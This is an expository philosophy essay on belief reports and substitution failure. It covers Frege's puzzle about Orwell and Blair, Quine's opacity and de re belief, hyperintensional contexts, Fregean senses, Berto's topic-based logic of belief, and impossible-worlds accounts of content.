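# The Opacity of Belief and Whether Attitudes Must Stay the Same under Equivalent Descriptions

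## Belief reports and the kinds of equivalence

A belief report is a sentence used to say what somebody believes, such as "Anna believes that Orwell is a writer". Philosophers class belief with hope, fear, doubt and knowledge as propositional attitudes, states in which a person takes some stance toward a content. In Anna's case, the content is what she believes, as distinct from the sentence that expresses it and from her attitude toward it. In most sentences, replacing one name of a thing with another name of the same thing keeps a true sentence true. In a belief report, the same replacement often seems to make a true sentence false, and since the 1890s philosophers have disagreed about why. The disagreement began with names but now also covers mathematical statements, logical equivalents and sentences that differ only in phrasing. It also raises the question of whether a person's attitudes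 must stay the same when one description is replaced by an equivalent one.

### Frege's puzzle

"George Orwell" was the pen name of Eric Blair. Suppose that in 1937 Anna reads *The Road to Wigan Pier* and concludes that Orwell is a writer. She also buys her bacon from a shopkeeper she knows as Eric Blair, and she is sure that he is no writer. She has never connected the two. Now consider this inference:

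1. Orwell is Blair.
2. Anna believes that Orwell is a writer.
3. Therefore, Anna believes that Blair is a writer.

Lines 1 and 2 are true, but line 3 seems false, and Anna would reject it. Yet the step to line 3 uses a rule that seems clearly valid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* calls this rule Identity Elimination. Given "a is b", it lets us replace "a" with "b" in a true sentence containing "a". Nobody objects when the rule takes us from "Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia" to "Constantinople straddles Europe and Asia".

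The substitution rule rests on Leibniz's Law, which holds that an object has the same properties whatever anyone calls it. Hardly anyone wants to give up that law. But the rule is about words rather than objects, so the law supports it only where the words around a name attribute a property to the thing named. Taylor (1998), in *Propositional attitude statements*, illustrates this with the older example of Hesperus and Phosphorus, the evening star and the morning star, which are both the planet Venus. If "Hammurabi believed that … often rose in the evening" were simply a long predicate, true or false of Venus, it could not matter which name filled the gap. The choice of name does seem to matter, which suggests that belief reports are not simple predications, but it is hard to say what they are instead.

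Anna's ignorance of line 1 explains why she doesn't draw the conclusion, but it doesn't solve the puzzle. We are the ones making the inference, and we never assumed that she knows line 1. The puzzle is how a good rule could take us from two truths to a falsehood. Worse, the same rule would prove that she does know line 1. Anna surely realises that Orwell is Orwell, so if we can replace the second "Orwell" with "Blair", it follows that she realises that Orwell is Blair.

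The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* sets out two arguments that line 3 is false, both of which it traces to the philosopher Saul Kripke. One relies on a principle called Disquotation: if a person sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence, she believes what the sentence expresses. Anna accepts "Blair is not a writer", so she believes that Blair is not a writer. If line 3 were also true, she would believe a proposition and its negation, and we would have to call her irrational, which seems unfair when she merely lacks a piece of information.

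The other argument uses the converse principle: if a person sincerely, reflectively and competently denies a sentence or withholds acceptance from it, she does not believe what it expresses. Anna denies "Blair is a writer", so line 3 is false, and anyone who also derives line 3 by substitution is committed to a contradiction. This argument needs no premise about Anna's rationality, but its principle is easier to doubt, since a person might believe something and fail to recognise a sentence that expresses it. Kripke did not accept that these arguments refute substitution. He thought something was wrong with our practice of reporting beliefs.

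Frege introduced the puzzle with identity statements in his 1892 essay, known in English as *Sense and Reference*. "a = a" is trivial and can be known without looking at the world, but "a = b" may be a discovery. His example is the finding that the same sun rises every morning, which was important to astronomy. One puzzle is why "Orwell is a writer" and "Blair is a writer" can teach different things to someone who understands both. Another is why the corresponding belief reports seem to differ in truth. If a belief report reflects what a sentence can teach the believer, a single solution may solve both puzzles. Frege thought it did, and argued that a name inside a belief report stands for a way of presenting the object rather than the object itself.

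### Opacity, and believing something of a thing

An opaque context is a place in a sentence where replacing one expression with another for the same thing can change whether the sentence is true. The standard term comes from the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who calls this failure of replacement the first test of "referential opacity" in his essay "Reference and Modality", in *From a Logical Point of View*.

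Exchanging two names for the same thing can also change the truth of sentences that are not belief reports. "'Istanbul' has eight letters" is true, but it becomes false if "Constantinople" replaces "Istanbul", because the quotation marks make the sentence about a word. Quine's other well-known example is harder to classify. The painter Giorgione was so called because of his size, and Giorgione was Barbarelli, but Barbarelli was not so called because of his size. The name refers to the painter in the ordinary way, but "so" refers back to whichever name the speaker has just used. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls the word "opacity" loaded, because it suggests that a name in such a position has stopped referring normally, which is only one theory of what goes wrong. The word can be used without accepting that theory if it means only that exchanging names can change whether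 a sentence is true.

Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, showed that treating belief reports as opaque keeps us from saying whom a belief is about. Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously, and he takes the man for a spy. Ralph also vaguely knows of a grey-haired pillar of the community, whom he once saw at the beach and does not take for a spy. Both men are Bernard J. Ortcutt. If we treat the clause after "believes that" as sealed off, we can say without contradiction that Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy and does not believe that the man at the beach is one. But then neither report relates Ralph to Ortcutt, and we cannot say that there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy. This differs from saying that Ralph believes there are spies, which most of us believe without having anybody in mind.

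Quine's remedy was to distinguish two forms of report. One relates a person to a whole proposition, and the description inside it matters. The other relates a believer to an attribute, such as being a spy, and to the thing he believes has it. Ralph believes *of* Ortcutt that he is a spy, and this stays true whatever we call Ortcutt. Ralph also believes of Ortcutt that he is not a spy. Quine denied that this amounts to a contradictory belief, since we need not combine the two into a belief of Ortcutt that he both is and is not a spy. Likewise, Anna believes of one man that he is a writer and also that he isn't.

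Philosophers call the two forms *de re* (of the thing) and *de dicto* (of what is said). The distinction explains why people waver over line 3. Many will concede the point when told that "she does believe it of Blair, she just wouldn't put it like that", but they may only have switched from one reading to the other.

Philosophers dispute how freely a speaker may make that move. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example from Ernest Sosa in which a commanding officer wants the shortest member of the platoon to go first tomorrow but doesn't know who that is. The captain, who knows, tells Smith, "The CO wants you to go first." This is natural to say, but if it is also literally true, then someone can want something of a person without being acquainted with him at all. By the same reasoning, anyone who works out that the shortest spy is a spy believes of a particular person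 that he is a spy, despite having nothing to tell the police. One reply is that the captain's remark is natural because the officer would get what he wants if Smith went first, but that this isn't enough to make the remark true.

### Extensional, intensional and hyperintensional contexts

The substitutions so far have involved names and descriptions. The same question arises when one whole sentence is substituted for another. Philosophers classify contexts by how small a difference between the two sentences can change the truth value of the larger sentence containing them.

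- An **extensional** context registers only truth value. "It is not the case that …" is one: put any true sentence in the gap and the result is false.
- An **intensional** context can distinguish sentences with the same truth value but not necessarily equivalent ones, meaning sentences true in exactly the same possible circumstances. "Necessarily, nine is greater than seven" is true and "Necessarily, Paris is in France" is false, although both embedded sentences are true.
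- A **hyperintensional** context can distinguish even necessarily equivalent sentences. Belief seems to be the obvious case. Someone may believe that if Rome is in Italy then Rome is in Italy, and have no opinion on Fermat's Last Theorem, which is just as incapable of being false.

Quine argues for a link between this scheme and opacity. He considers a context in which logically equivalent sentences can replace each other, and supposes that it is not opaque, so that terms for the same thing can replace each other too. He then takes any two sentences *p* and *q* with the same truth value, where putting *p* into the context makes a true sentence.

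1. Consider the class of all things *x* such that *x* = *x* and *p*. If *p* is true, everything belongs to this class. If *p* is false, nothing does.
2. So *p* is logically equivalent to the statement that this class is the universal class, and that statement can replace *p*.
3. Since *q* has the same truth value as *p*, the class built in the same way from *q* is the very same class. Its name can replace the first one.
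4. The result is logically equivalent to *q*, which can now replace it.

We have replaced *p* with *q* solely because they have the same truth value, so the context was extensional. A context such as "necessarily", which allows substitution of logically equivalent sentences but is not extensional, must therefore be opaque.

Replacing a term with a description of the same thing can change whether a claim about necessity is true. When astronomers counted nine planets, "necessarily, nine is greater than seven" was true, but "necessarily, the number of planets is greater than seven" was false, because there might have been seven or fewer. Kripke argued that a proper name, by contrast, stands for the same thing in every possible circumstance we use it to describe, so "Jupiter might never have formed" is about Jupiter. If we exchange only proper names for the same thing, claims about necessity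 keep their truth value. This restriction doesn't solve the problem for belief, because "Orwell" and "Blair" are already proper names, and exchanging them can still change whether a belief report is true.

The logician M. J. Cresswell introduced the word "hyperintensional" in *Hyperintensional Logic* (1975) for contexts "which do not respect logical equivalence". Two sentences are logically equivalent when logic alone proves that they have the same truth value, whatever their non-logical words mean. Cresswell imagined a person so blind to logic that he believes *p* but not its double negation, and added that anyone who finds this far-fetched can think of more complicated equivalences. The case is a difficulty for a popular theory that identifies a proposition with the set of possible worlds (complete ways things could be) in which it is true. Logically equivalent sentences are true in the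 same worlds, so on this theory they express the same proposition, and it is hard to see how a person could both believe and not believe it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021), the word now applies more broadly, to any context in which exchanging necessary equivalents can change the truth value, including mathematical and metaphysical equivalents.

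The change in usage affects what the famous examples prove. "The man in the brown hat is a spy" and "the man at the beach is a spy" could have differed in truth if two men had been involved, so Ralph's case shows only that belief is not extensional. If Kripke is right about names, "Orwell is a writer" and "Blair is a writer" are true in the same possible circumstances, so Anna's case shows that belief is hyperintensional in the present sense. It does not show that belief is hyperintensional in Cresswell's sense, because logic alone cannot prove that Orwell is Blair. To show that, we need an example of someone who makes a logical mistake.

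### How two descriptions can be equivalent

"Equivalent" therefore covers several relations, and a claim that is true of one may be false of another. The table sorts them by what a competent speaker would have to do to find out that the two sentences are equivalent.

| Kind of equivalence | Example | What it takes to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Same reference, discoverable only by investigation | "Orwell is a writer" / "Blair is a writer" | Evidence about the world |
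| Necessary or mathematical equivalence | "2 + 2 = 4" / "Equilateral triangles are equiangular" | Mathematical proof or instruction |
| Logical equivalence that takes work to see | "Either Ann is in or exactly one of Bob and Cy is, but not both" / "Either Cy is in or exactly one of Ann and Bob is, but not both" | Reasoning alone, but more than a moment of it |
| Obvious equivalence | "It is windy and rainy" / "It is rainy and windy"; "The cup is left of the plate" / "The plate is right of the cup" | Understanding the sentences |
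| Difference of format only | "The shop opens at nine." / the same words in capitals, without the full stop | Reading |

(The pair about Ann, Bob and Cy is true when one of them is in or all three are. Most people will want a pencil.)

The rows are not ordered by logical strength. On Kripke's view of names, the Orwell pair is also necessarily equivalent, but it is in the first row because no proof would have helped Anna. The cup and plate pair is equivalent because of the meanings of "left" and "right", so the equivalence is not strictly logical. It is still obvious, in the sense that any competent speaker recognises it without new information or more than trivial reasoning. Ignorance is a good excuse for treating the two sides differently in the first row, and limited reasoning is a good excuse in the third, but neither excuse is available in the fourth.

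A few cases are hard to classify. "Mary is eating an ice cream" is logically equivalent to "Mary is eating an ice cream, and John is either eating chips or not", and it takes very little thought to see why. But the second sentence is also about John, so the two differ in subject matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person can see that Mary is eating an ice cream without seeing anything that concerns John. Synonyms are hard to classify too. "Lawyer" and "attorney" have the same dictionary definition, but in an example that goes back to Benson Mates, a speaker may suspect that many people doubt that everyone believes that all lawyers are attorneys, without suspecting that many people doubt that everyone believes that all lawyers are lawyers. So the choice between synonyms can matter even when the speaker finds their equivalence obvious, if the report concerns what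 others make of it.

Hyperintensional expressions cannot all be ranked on a single scale of fineness. Compare "Lois Lane knows that …" with "… because Clark Kent loves the Guggenheim Museum". Lois can know that Clark Kent is in New York without knowing that Superman is. But if Clark Kent is in New York because he loves the museum, then so is Superman. The reverse happens with "Clark Kent loves the museum" and "'Clark Kent loves the museum' is true". Lois knows one if and only if she knows the other, but the sentence is true because Clark Kent loves the museum, whereas he does not love the museum because he loves the museum. Each expression makes a distinction that the other does not, so showing that belief is hyperintensional does not establish which equivalents it distinguishes.

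### Three questions

The examples raise three questions that are easy to confuse: what belief reports mean and when they are true, how minds actually store and use beliefs, and what rationality requires of a believer who meets the same content twice.

Suppose that a theory of meaning implies that line 3 is true after all, because a report that names Blair concerns only the man himself. Anna's state of mind is still the same. She expects books from Orwell and bacon from Blair, and a psychologist still has to explain how she can think of one man as if he were two. The theory doesn't imply that she is irrational either, unless we add that nobody can rationally believe a proposition and its negation, even under such different guises. A guise is a way in which a content or an object is presented to a believer, who may fail to recognise it under another guise.

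Psychological facts don't easily settle what belief reports mean, either. "Windy and rainy" and "rainy and windy" seem to express the same thing, but a tired or distracted person can miss even the simplest inference. A psychologist who posited a separate content for every such lapse would end up with about as many contents as sentences. Psychological realism therefore supports finer distinctions between contents than our ordinary sense of when two people have said the same thing does.

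What people believe is separate from what rationality requires of them. Formal logics of belief commonly imply logical omniscience, meaning that a person believes every logical truth and every consequence of her beliefs, which no human being does. Some logicians reply that the formulas describe what a person's beliefs commit her to. That may be defensible as a claim about rationality, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it leaves us without a logic of belief itself. Even a logically perfect reasoner could be certain that water is water and still, before any chemistry, be unsure whether water is H₂O, because logic alone does not establish that they are the same.

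Frege's puzzle seems hard to escape partly because the usual argument for it draws on all three questions. It starts from a psychological fact, that Anna accepts one sentence and denies another. It adds a judgement about what reason requires, that she is not irrational, and concludes that line 3 is false, which is a claim about the meaning of a report. Disquotation connects the psychological fact to that conclusion. A philosopher who wants to keep the exchange of names for the same thing can attack the argument at any of these points.

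## Accounts on which equivalent sentences have different contents

Anna can believe that it is raining in Leeds and doubt that it is raining in Hull without creating a puzzle, because these are two different things to believe. The oldest solution to Frege's puzzle treats her attitudes about Orwell and Blair in the same way. Anna believes one content, which she would express by saying "Orwell is a writer", and rejects another, which she would express by saying "Blair is a writer". The contents are different even though they concern the same man, so Anna conforms to the principle that a rational person takes the same attitude toward the same content.

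Part of the case for this solution comes from how people act. In *Intuition and the Substitution Argument*, Heck recalls that Lex Luthor, Superman's enemy, knows that Superman is allergic to kryptonite and often tries to expose him to it. Superman works at a newspaper under the name Clark Kent, so Luthor could hide some kryptonite in Clark's desk. He never does, because he doesn't know that Clark is allergic. If knowing about the allergy only meant knowing which man has it, Luthor's behaviour would make no sense.

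Jennifer Saul has questioned how much we can infer from the way people talk about such cases. People who know that Superman is Clark still say "Superman gets better tables than Clark Kent", but nobody would say "Superman gets better tables than Superman". The first sentence has no attitude verb, and both names refer to the same man, so swapping them shouldn't affect its truth. The natural response is that the sentence is strictly false but conveys something true. Saul asks why we shouldn't say the same of "Luthor doesn't know that Clark is allergic".

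Heck replies that the evidence differs between the two cases. The only reason to think the restaurant remark is true is that people make it. For Luthor there is a separate argument, which first aims to show that his belief about Superman is distinct from his belief about Clark, and only then draws a conclusion about reports. If that argument works, explaining why speakers say false things will not answer it. But getting from two beliefs to two contents takes a further step, since a person might believe one content in two ways. Frege took that step because he thought that the way an object is presented is part of what a person believes.

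### Sense and reference

Frege held that a name has a reference, which is the thing it names, and a sense, which is the way it presents that thing. Someone who understands the name grasps its sense, and the sense determines the reference. The senses of the words in a sentence combine into the sense of the whole sentence, which Frege called a thought. He used "thought" for the content of a belief, not for an episode in somebody's mind. Two people can grasp the same thought, and one may believe it while the other doubts it.

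To explain belief reports, he added the claim that a name after a verb such as "believes" or "knows" refers to its ordinary sense, not its ordinary reference (Goodman and Lederman 2019, *Sense, reference and substitution*). The standard example concerns Hammurabi, the Babylonian king.

1. When "Hesperus is Phosphorus" stands alone, both names refer to Venus. One presents it as a body visible in the evening, the other as a body visible in the morning.
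2. In "Hammurabi knew that Hesperus is Hesperus", both names refer to the evening sense. The clause after "knew" refers to a trivial thought that contains this sense twice, and Hammurabi knew that thought.
3. In "Hammurabi knew that Hesperus is Phosphorus", the clause refers to a thought that contains the evening sense once and the morning sense once. Hammurabi did not know it.
4. Astronomers discovered that a single planet appears in the evening and in the morning. They did not discover that the two senses are the same, which is what we would need in order to exchange the names inside the report.

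The theory therefore explains why substitution fails. On this account, a belief report is a simple predication that relates a person to a thought. Because thoughts are not sentences, a Babylonian who knows no English can stand in the same relation to them as we do.

It is harder to say what senses are. Rudolf Carnap modelled the sense of a name as a function that takes each possible world and returns the thing the name picks out there. If Kripke is right that a name picks out the same thing in every possible world, the functions for "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both return Venus in every world where Venus exists. They are then the same function, so Carnap's model gives the two names the same sense. A Fregean who accepts Kripke's view of names needs senses that are more fine-grained than these functions.

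### Mates's synonyms

If two words have the same sense, they should be interchangeable in every belief report, since they will refer to the same thing as each other both inside the report and outside it. Mates's example of lawyers and attorneys is meant to show that this is false. A cautious philosopher may use the two words as synonyms and still doubt that whoever believes that all lawyers are lawyers believes that all lawyers are attorneys. Yet nobody doubts that whoever believes that all lawyers are lawyers believes that all lawyers are lawyers. We can construct a similar example for any pair of synonyms, so the argument threatens to show that no two words have the same sense.

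Alonzo Church replied in 1954 that the doubt is about words, and he supported this with an example from translation. A German translator would use the same phrase for "fortnight" and "period of fourteen days", so in German there would be nothing left to doubt. On this view, the philosopher is wondering whether everyone who accepts one English sentence also accepts another, not whether everyone who believes a certain thought believes that very thought. The reply is plausible for her, since she understands both expressions, but the translation test is weaker than it looks because a translator who uses one phrase for two may have dropped part of what the speaker was reporting.

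A Fregean could also deny that the words share a sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses David Ripley's example "All woodchucks are whistle-pigs". The two words name the same animal, but a person could learn from a zoologist that the sentence is true. Someone might pick up both words in the ordinary way and still wonder whether woodchucks are whistle-pigs, so it is reasonable to give the words different senses. But if "lawyer" and "attorney" differ in sense for the same reason, hardly any two words will have the same sense, and there will be almost as many thoughts as sentences.

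Some Fregeans point out that Mates's cases put one belief report inside another. They think that a word takes on a further sense at each level of embedding, so two words could share their ordinary sense but differ in these further senses. It isn't clear what the further senses would be, or when anybody learns them, since nobody teaches us a separate meaning of "attorney" for reports about what people doubt that others believe.

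Church's reply seems to me the best of the three when the speaker regards the words as synonyms. When she doesn't, it seems right to assign them different senses.

Timothy Williamson, who accuses fine-grained theories of overfitting, would distrust our judgements about both.

### Does the logic of identity survive?

Many philosophers have valued Frege's theory because it seems to let us keep the rule that names for the same thing are interchangeable, though Frege did not give this reason himself. David Kaplan wrote in 1968 that apparent failures of the rule come from confusion about what a name stands for in a given place in a sentence, so that we need no special logic for belief. Carnap did not accept senses, but he thought that keeping the rule was the strongest argument for them.

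"If Jane has tenure, then Jane has tenure" is valid, even though a speaker could use it to say something false by meaning a different Jane each time. On Kaplan's view, a false use of "If Orwell is Blair and Anna knows that Orwell is Orwell, then Anna knows that Orwell is Blair" is similar, because "Blair" refers to a man near the beginning and to a sense at the end.

Goodman and Lederman argue that this defence fails. Their own example is Venus, but the argument works equally well for Anna and for Ben, a friend of hers who knows about the pen name:

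1. If Orwell is Blair and Anna knows that Orwell is Orwell, then Anna knows that Orwell is Blair.
2. If Ben knows that Orwell is Blair, then Orwell is Blair.
3. If Ben knows that Orwell is Blair and Anna knows that Orwell is Orwell, then Anna knows that Orwell is Blair.

Line 2 is an instance of the principle that whatever anyone knows is true. Lines 1 and 2 together entail line 3 by propositional logic, because if Ben knows the identity, then the identity holds, as line 1 requires. So if lines 1 and 2 are valid, line 3 is valid too. But in line 3 "Orwell" and "Blair" always come after exactly one knowledge verb, so by Frege's own doctrine each name refers to its sense throughout. Line 3 is therefore false without any equivocation, since Ben knows about the pen name and Anna doesn't. That means line 3 isn't valid, so line 1 isn't valid either.

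The argument does not need line 2 to be strictly valid, which someone might deny because "knows" is not a logical word. Line 2 surely has whatever good status we want the claims of a systematic theory of knowledge to have, and the argument still works if we replace validity with that status. Frege also thought that the clause after "knows" has two roles, because a speaker who says that someone knows something presupposes that it is true. Goodman and Lederman avoid this complication by replacing knowledge with truth, so that line 2 becomes "If the thought that Orwell is Blair is a true thought, then Orwell is Blair".

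A more popular reply restricts the rule to sentences in which each expression is in the scope of the same number of attitude verbs every time it occurs. Line 1 is not such a sentence, so it is not a counterexample to the restricted rule. Goodman and Lederman agree that a Fregean can accept the restricted rule, but they deny that this vindicates the original one. The same restriction would protect the absurd rule "If someone knows that *p*, then not-*p*" from counterexamples, because *p* occurs once in the scope of "knows" and once outside it, so every instance is excluded.

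One could instead say that the context shifts within line 3. If somebody says "If today is Christmas, then tomorrow is Boxing Day" and midnight strikes halfway through, what they say may be false without being a counterexample to anything. Perhaps the context likewise assigns a sense to the man himself, and the assignment changes between the two names in "Anna knows that Orwell is Blair". Cian Dorr has argued that Fregeans should accept something like this. But it differs from Frege's own view, on which each name has its own sense, and from the equivocation that Kaplan had in mind.

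The argument is compatible with there being two contents, and Goodman and Lederman say that they don't intend it as a criticism of Fregean accounts of attitude reports. A Fregean who accepts the two contents can still hold that an object has the same properties whatever anyone calls it, but must admit that the rule for exchanging names has false instances.

### Adding a topic

Contents can also differ in what they are about. Stephen Yablo's *Aboutness* (2014) is the main work on this idea, and Berto (2022) uses it in *Topics of Thought* to build a logic of belief. In a chapter written with Peter Hawke, he treats the content of a sentence as a pair consisting of the set of possible worlds in which the sentence is true and its topic, or subject matter. "2 + 2 = 4" and "Equilateral triangles are equiangular" are true in the same worlds, but only the second is about triangles, so they have different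 contents.

A topic often corresponds to a question. The question of how many stars there are sorts the possible worlds into groups: those with no stars, those with one, and so on. Yablo lets the groups overlap, because a question such as where to find a good Italian restaurant in Amsterdam may have several correct answers. But his approach can't distinguish the topics of "Hobbes squared the circle" and "Daniel Nolan squared the circle". The sentences are about different people, but neither is true in any possible world, so no grouping of possible worlds can separate them.

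Berto gets round this by not saying what topics are. He only lays down rules for them:

- **Topics have parts.** We can fuse any two topics *x* and *y* into a larger topic, *x* ⊕ *y*. Order and grouping make no difference, and fusing a topic with itself adds nothing. One topic is part of another if fusing them just gives the other, as arithmetic is part of mathematics.
- **"Not" adds no topic.** "Jane is not a lawyer" is about exactly what "Jane is a lawyer" is about.
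- **"And" and "or" add no topic of their own.** "John is tall and handsome" and "John is tall or handsome" are both about John's height and looks.

The rules for "not", "and" and "or" are plausible because it is hard to imagine a conversation in which "Jane is a lawyer" would be on topic and "Jane is not a lawyer" would change the subject. Negation stays on topic even when a chief executive says that today's meeting will cover only what people should do, not what they needn't do. If one colleague says that Jane should phone the client, another can answer that she need not without changing the subject.

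With these rules we can work out which logical equivalents differ in content. Write |A| for the set of worlds in which A is true, W for the set of all possible worlds, and t(A) for the topic of A. For "A and (B or not B)":

- |A and (B or not B)| = |A| ∩ W = |A|
- t(A and (B or not B)) = t(A) ⊕ t(B) ⊕ t(B) = t(A) ⊕ t(B)

The truth conditions are those of A, but the topic is larger unless the topic of B was already part of the topic of A. The content is therefore different. For "A and B" and "B and A", neither component changes:

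- |A| ∩ |B| = |B| ∩ |A|
- t(A) ⊕ t(B) = t(B) ⊕ t(A)

So a person can believe that Mary is eating an ice cream without believing anything about John's chips, but she cannot believe that it is windy and rainy without believing that it is rainy and windy.

The same machinery limits which consequences of a person's beliefs she must also believe. In Berto's logic, belief carries over to a consequence only if the consequence introduces no new topic. Anyone who believes that Lisa is rich and happy believes that she is rich. But someone who believes that it is raining need not believe that either it is raining or there is life on Kepler-442b, a distant planet she may never have heard of.

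Some philosophers prefer to build contents out of parts arranged like the words of a sentence. This also distinguishes "2 + 2 = 4" from the claim about triangles, because only the first has the number 2 as a part. Berto objects that the content of "John is not tall" will then include a part for "not". If a content's parts determined its topic, the sentence would be partly about negation, but a person who thinks that John isn't tall is not thinking about negation.

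Two examples from Berto and Hawke suggest that topics are needed in addition to truth conditions, because neither can be worked out from the other. Two epidemiologists are watching two men, John Jackson and Jack Johnson. Dr X says, "Either Jackson is infected, or he isn't." Dr Y doesn't know which man is Jackson. She knows that the remark is true whatever happens, but not whom it is about. On another occasion, Dr X puts a string of negations in front of a remark about Jackson, and Dr Y loses count. She knows what the remark is about, but not whether it is bound to be true or bound to be false. She couldn't work out the missing information in either case, however hard she thought.

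Topics explain Anna's case much less well. Berto thinks that two names of one person probably don't differ in topic. "Caesar brought it about that Tully fell out of bed" may be true while "Caesar brought it about that Tully fell out of bed and is self-identical" is false, since Caesar had no influence over whether Tully is Tully. But the first sentence stays true if we replace "Tully" with "Cicero", another name of the same Roman. So what Caesar brought about seems to depend on the topic but not on which name is used. By this standard, "Orwell is a writer" and "Blair is a writer" have the same topic as well as the same truth conditions.

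Bjerring and Skipper, in *Hyperintensionality and Topicality*, find this hard to accept in a logic of belief, because it implies that anyone who believes that Cicero was a great orator also believes that Tully was, even if she denies it. They suggest that topics might depend on a person's information, so that "Cicero" and "Tully" introduce different topics for someone who doesn't know that they name the same man. This change would help with Anna's case, but it would also bring back something very like Frege's senses.

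### Adding impossible worlds

Another way to separate necessarily equivalent sentences is to add impossible worlds, which are ways things could not have been. Possible-worlds theories describe a person's beliefs by the worlds those beliefs leave open, and she believes whatever is true in all of them. Fermat's Last Theorem is true in every possible world, so on the standard theory everyone believes it. In 1970 Cresswell published a logic of belief that included impossible worlds, and the logicians Jaakko Hintikka and Veikko Rantala later developed the idea.

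Suppose a schoolgirl's beliefs leave open an impossible world in which the cubes of two positive whole numbers add up to a third cube. Fermat's Last Theorem is false in that world, so she doesn't believe the theorem. "If Rome is in Italy, then Rome is in Italy" is true in that world and every other world she leaves open, so she believes it. The two sentences now have different contents, because one is true in a world where the other is false.

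The method works for names too. We can add a world in which Orwell is a writer and Blair isn't, and say that Anna's beliefs don't rule it out. Some philosophers treat credence, or degree of belief, similarly by dividing it among epistemic scenarios that needn't be metaphysically possible. Impossible worlds would even make Carnap's version of senses workable, since "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" could pick out different bodies in some of them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the extra worlds would then provide the explanation, and the theory of senses would add little.

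On the most liberal view, a world can break all the rules of logic. For any two different sentences, there is an "open" world where one is true and the other isn't. In one such world, for example, "Jane is a lawyer and an expert footballer" is true but "Jane is a lawyer" isn't. Berto thinks that this trivialises the appeal to worlds, because all we know about a world where a sentence is true is that somebody stipulated that it is true there. We would also lose the difference between "Obama is not married", which is merely false, and "Jane is horribly late but not late", which sounds absurd to anyone who understands it. On this view, each is true in some worlds and false in others.

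Cresswell and Robert Stalnaker have pressed a more general objection.

Saying that "not A" is true exactly when A is false seems to settle its content. Suppose that C and D are necessarily equivalent but have different contents. Since C and D are false in the same circumstances, "not C" and "not D" are true in the same circumstances, and so they have the same content. By the same reasoning, "not not C" and "not not D" have the same content. If a doubly negated sentence has the same content as the original, then C and D also have the same content, contrary to the supposition.

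To escape, one has to hold that more than one content is true exactly when A is false. This is easy to justify on the topic account. A negation keeps the topic of the sentence it negates, so "not C" and "not D" differ in content even though they are true in the same worlds, and a double negation restores the original content. Defenders of open worlds have less to say in support of it, because whether "not A" is true in such a world does not depend on whether A is.

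### How finely should contents be cut?

Contents that differ whenever sentences differ are of little use, because people can say the same thing in different words. But if contents are too coarse, they won't explain why people can accept one sentence and doubt an equivalent one without being at fault.

Bjerring and Skipper argue that Berto's contents are too coarse in this way. If we build a logical equivalent of a sentence by adding only words like "not", "and" and "or", the new sentence has the same truth conditions, and it has the same topic because these words add none. It therefore has the same content, however long and confusing it is. The same holds for equivalents built from several sentences, such as the earlier pair that begin "Either Ann is in" and "Either Cy is in". Most people need pencil and paper to compare those two, but the topic account gives them the same content, just as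 it does "windy and rainy" and "rainy and windy".

Berto and Hawke are unsure whether sentences with the same truth conditions and the same topic must have the same content. Leaving that open doesn't help with belief, though, because in Berto's logic what a person believes depends only on truth conditions and topics. Another defence is that the person with the pencil doesn't yet know what the complicated sentence means. Bjerring and Skipper answer that someone with basic training in logic knows what all the connectives mean and may still fail to see the equivalence. One could add that her knowledge is divided among separate mental compartments, but then the compartments explain her mistake rather than the contents.

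Berto's best defence is that his logic is an idealisation, which leaves out the limits of people's reasoning in order to study the limits of their concepts. He and Aybüke Özgün add limits of memory when they turn to framing. The defence is fair for a model of one kind of limitation, but it means that topics cannot account for every innocent difference in attitude.

The difficulty is worse in mathematics. Cantor's theorem, that every set has more subsets than members, follows from the standard axioms of set theory. Suppose someone knows the axioms and that Cantor's theorem either holds or doesn't. The conjunction of what she knows entails the theorem and includes its topic. If that is enough to make the theorem's content part of the conjunction's content, and if anyone who knows a content knows its parts, then she knows the theorem without having proved anything. Berto and Hawke consider giving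 up either of these assumptions. They could also admit worlds where the axioms are true and the theorem is false, but those worlds would be logically impossible, and they worry that nothing would then stop them from admitting all other logically impossible worlds.

An account on which obvious equivalents have the same content and difficult ones don't faces a problem, because sameness of content is transitive. Some recent Fregeans come close to such an account. They give two sentences the same content if nobody could rationally regard one as true and the other as false. But we can get from the sentence about Ann to the sentence about Cy by a series of small changes, each of which any competent speaker would recognise as harmless. If no small change alters the content, the first and last sentences have the same content. Yet a person who hasn't seen the series can reasonably accept one and doubt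 the other.

So the Fregean can say that a fully rational person would see every logical equivalence, in which case the sentences about Ann and Cy express one thought and ordinary people are not fully rational. Or she can say that some small, obvious change alters the thought, although nobody could say which. The same problem arises if we restrict impossible worlds to those without obvious mistakes. If every small change preserves truth at a world, the whole series does too, and neither of the two sentences can be true there without the other.

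The accounts also vary in which differences in attitude they permit, and they can't be ranked from coarse to fine. The table shows whether each account lets a believer take different attitudes toward the two sentences in a pair because their contents differ.

| Pair | Fregean thoughts, by the test of rational acceptance | Worlds plus topic | Open impossible worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hesperus is bright" / "Phosphorus is bright" | Yes | No | Yes |
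| "2 + 2 = 4" / "Equilateral triangles are equiangular" | Yes, for someone who lacks the proof | Yes | Yes |
| "A" / "A and (B or not B)" | No, for someone who understands both | Yes, if B brings in a new topic | Yes |
| The sentences about Ann, Bob and Cy | Depends on how much reasoning we expect | No | Yes |
| "It is windy and rainy" / "It is rainy and windy" | No | No | Yes |

Sentences that use different names for Venus can express different Fregean thoughts, but they have the same topic. Topics do distinguish "A" from "A and (B or not B)", although the test of rational acceptance doesn't. Open worlds allow every difference in the table, which is a reason to be suspicious of them. If every change of wording changes the content, nobody can take two attitudes toward one content by accepting one sentence and rejecting another. The principle that attitudes should stay the same when the content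 does would then face no counterexamples, but it would never require anyone to change her mind.

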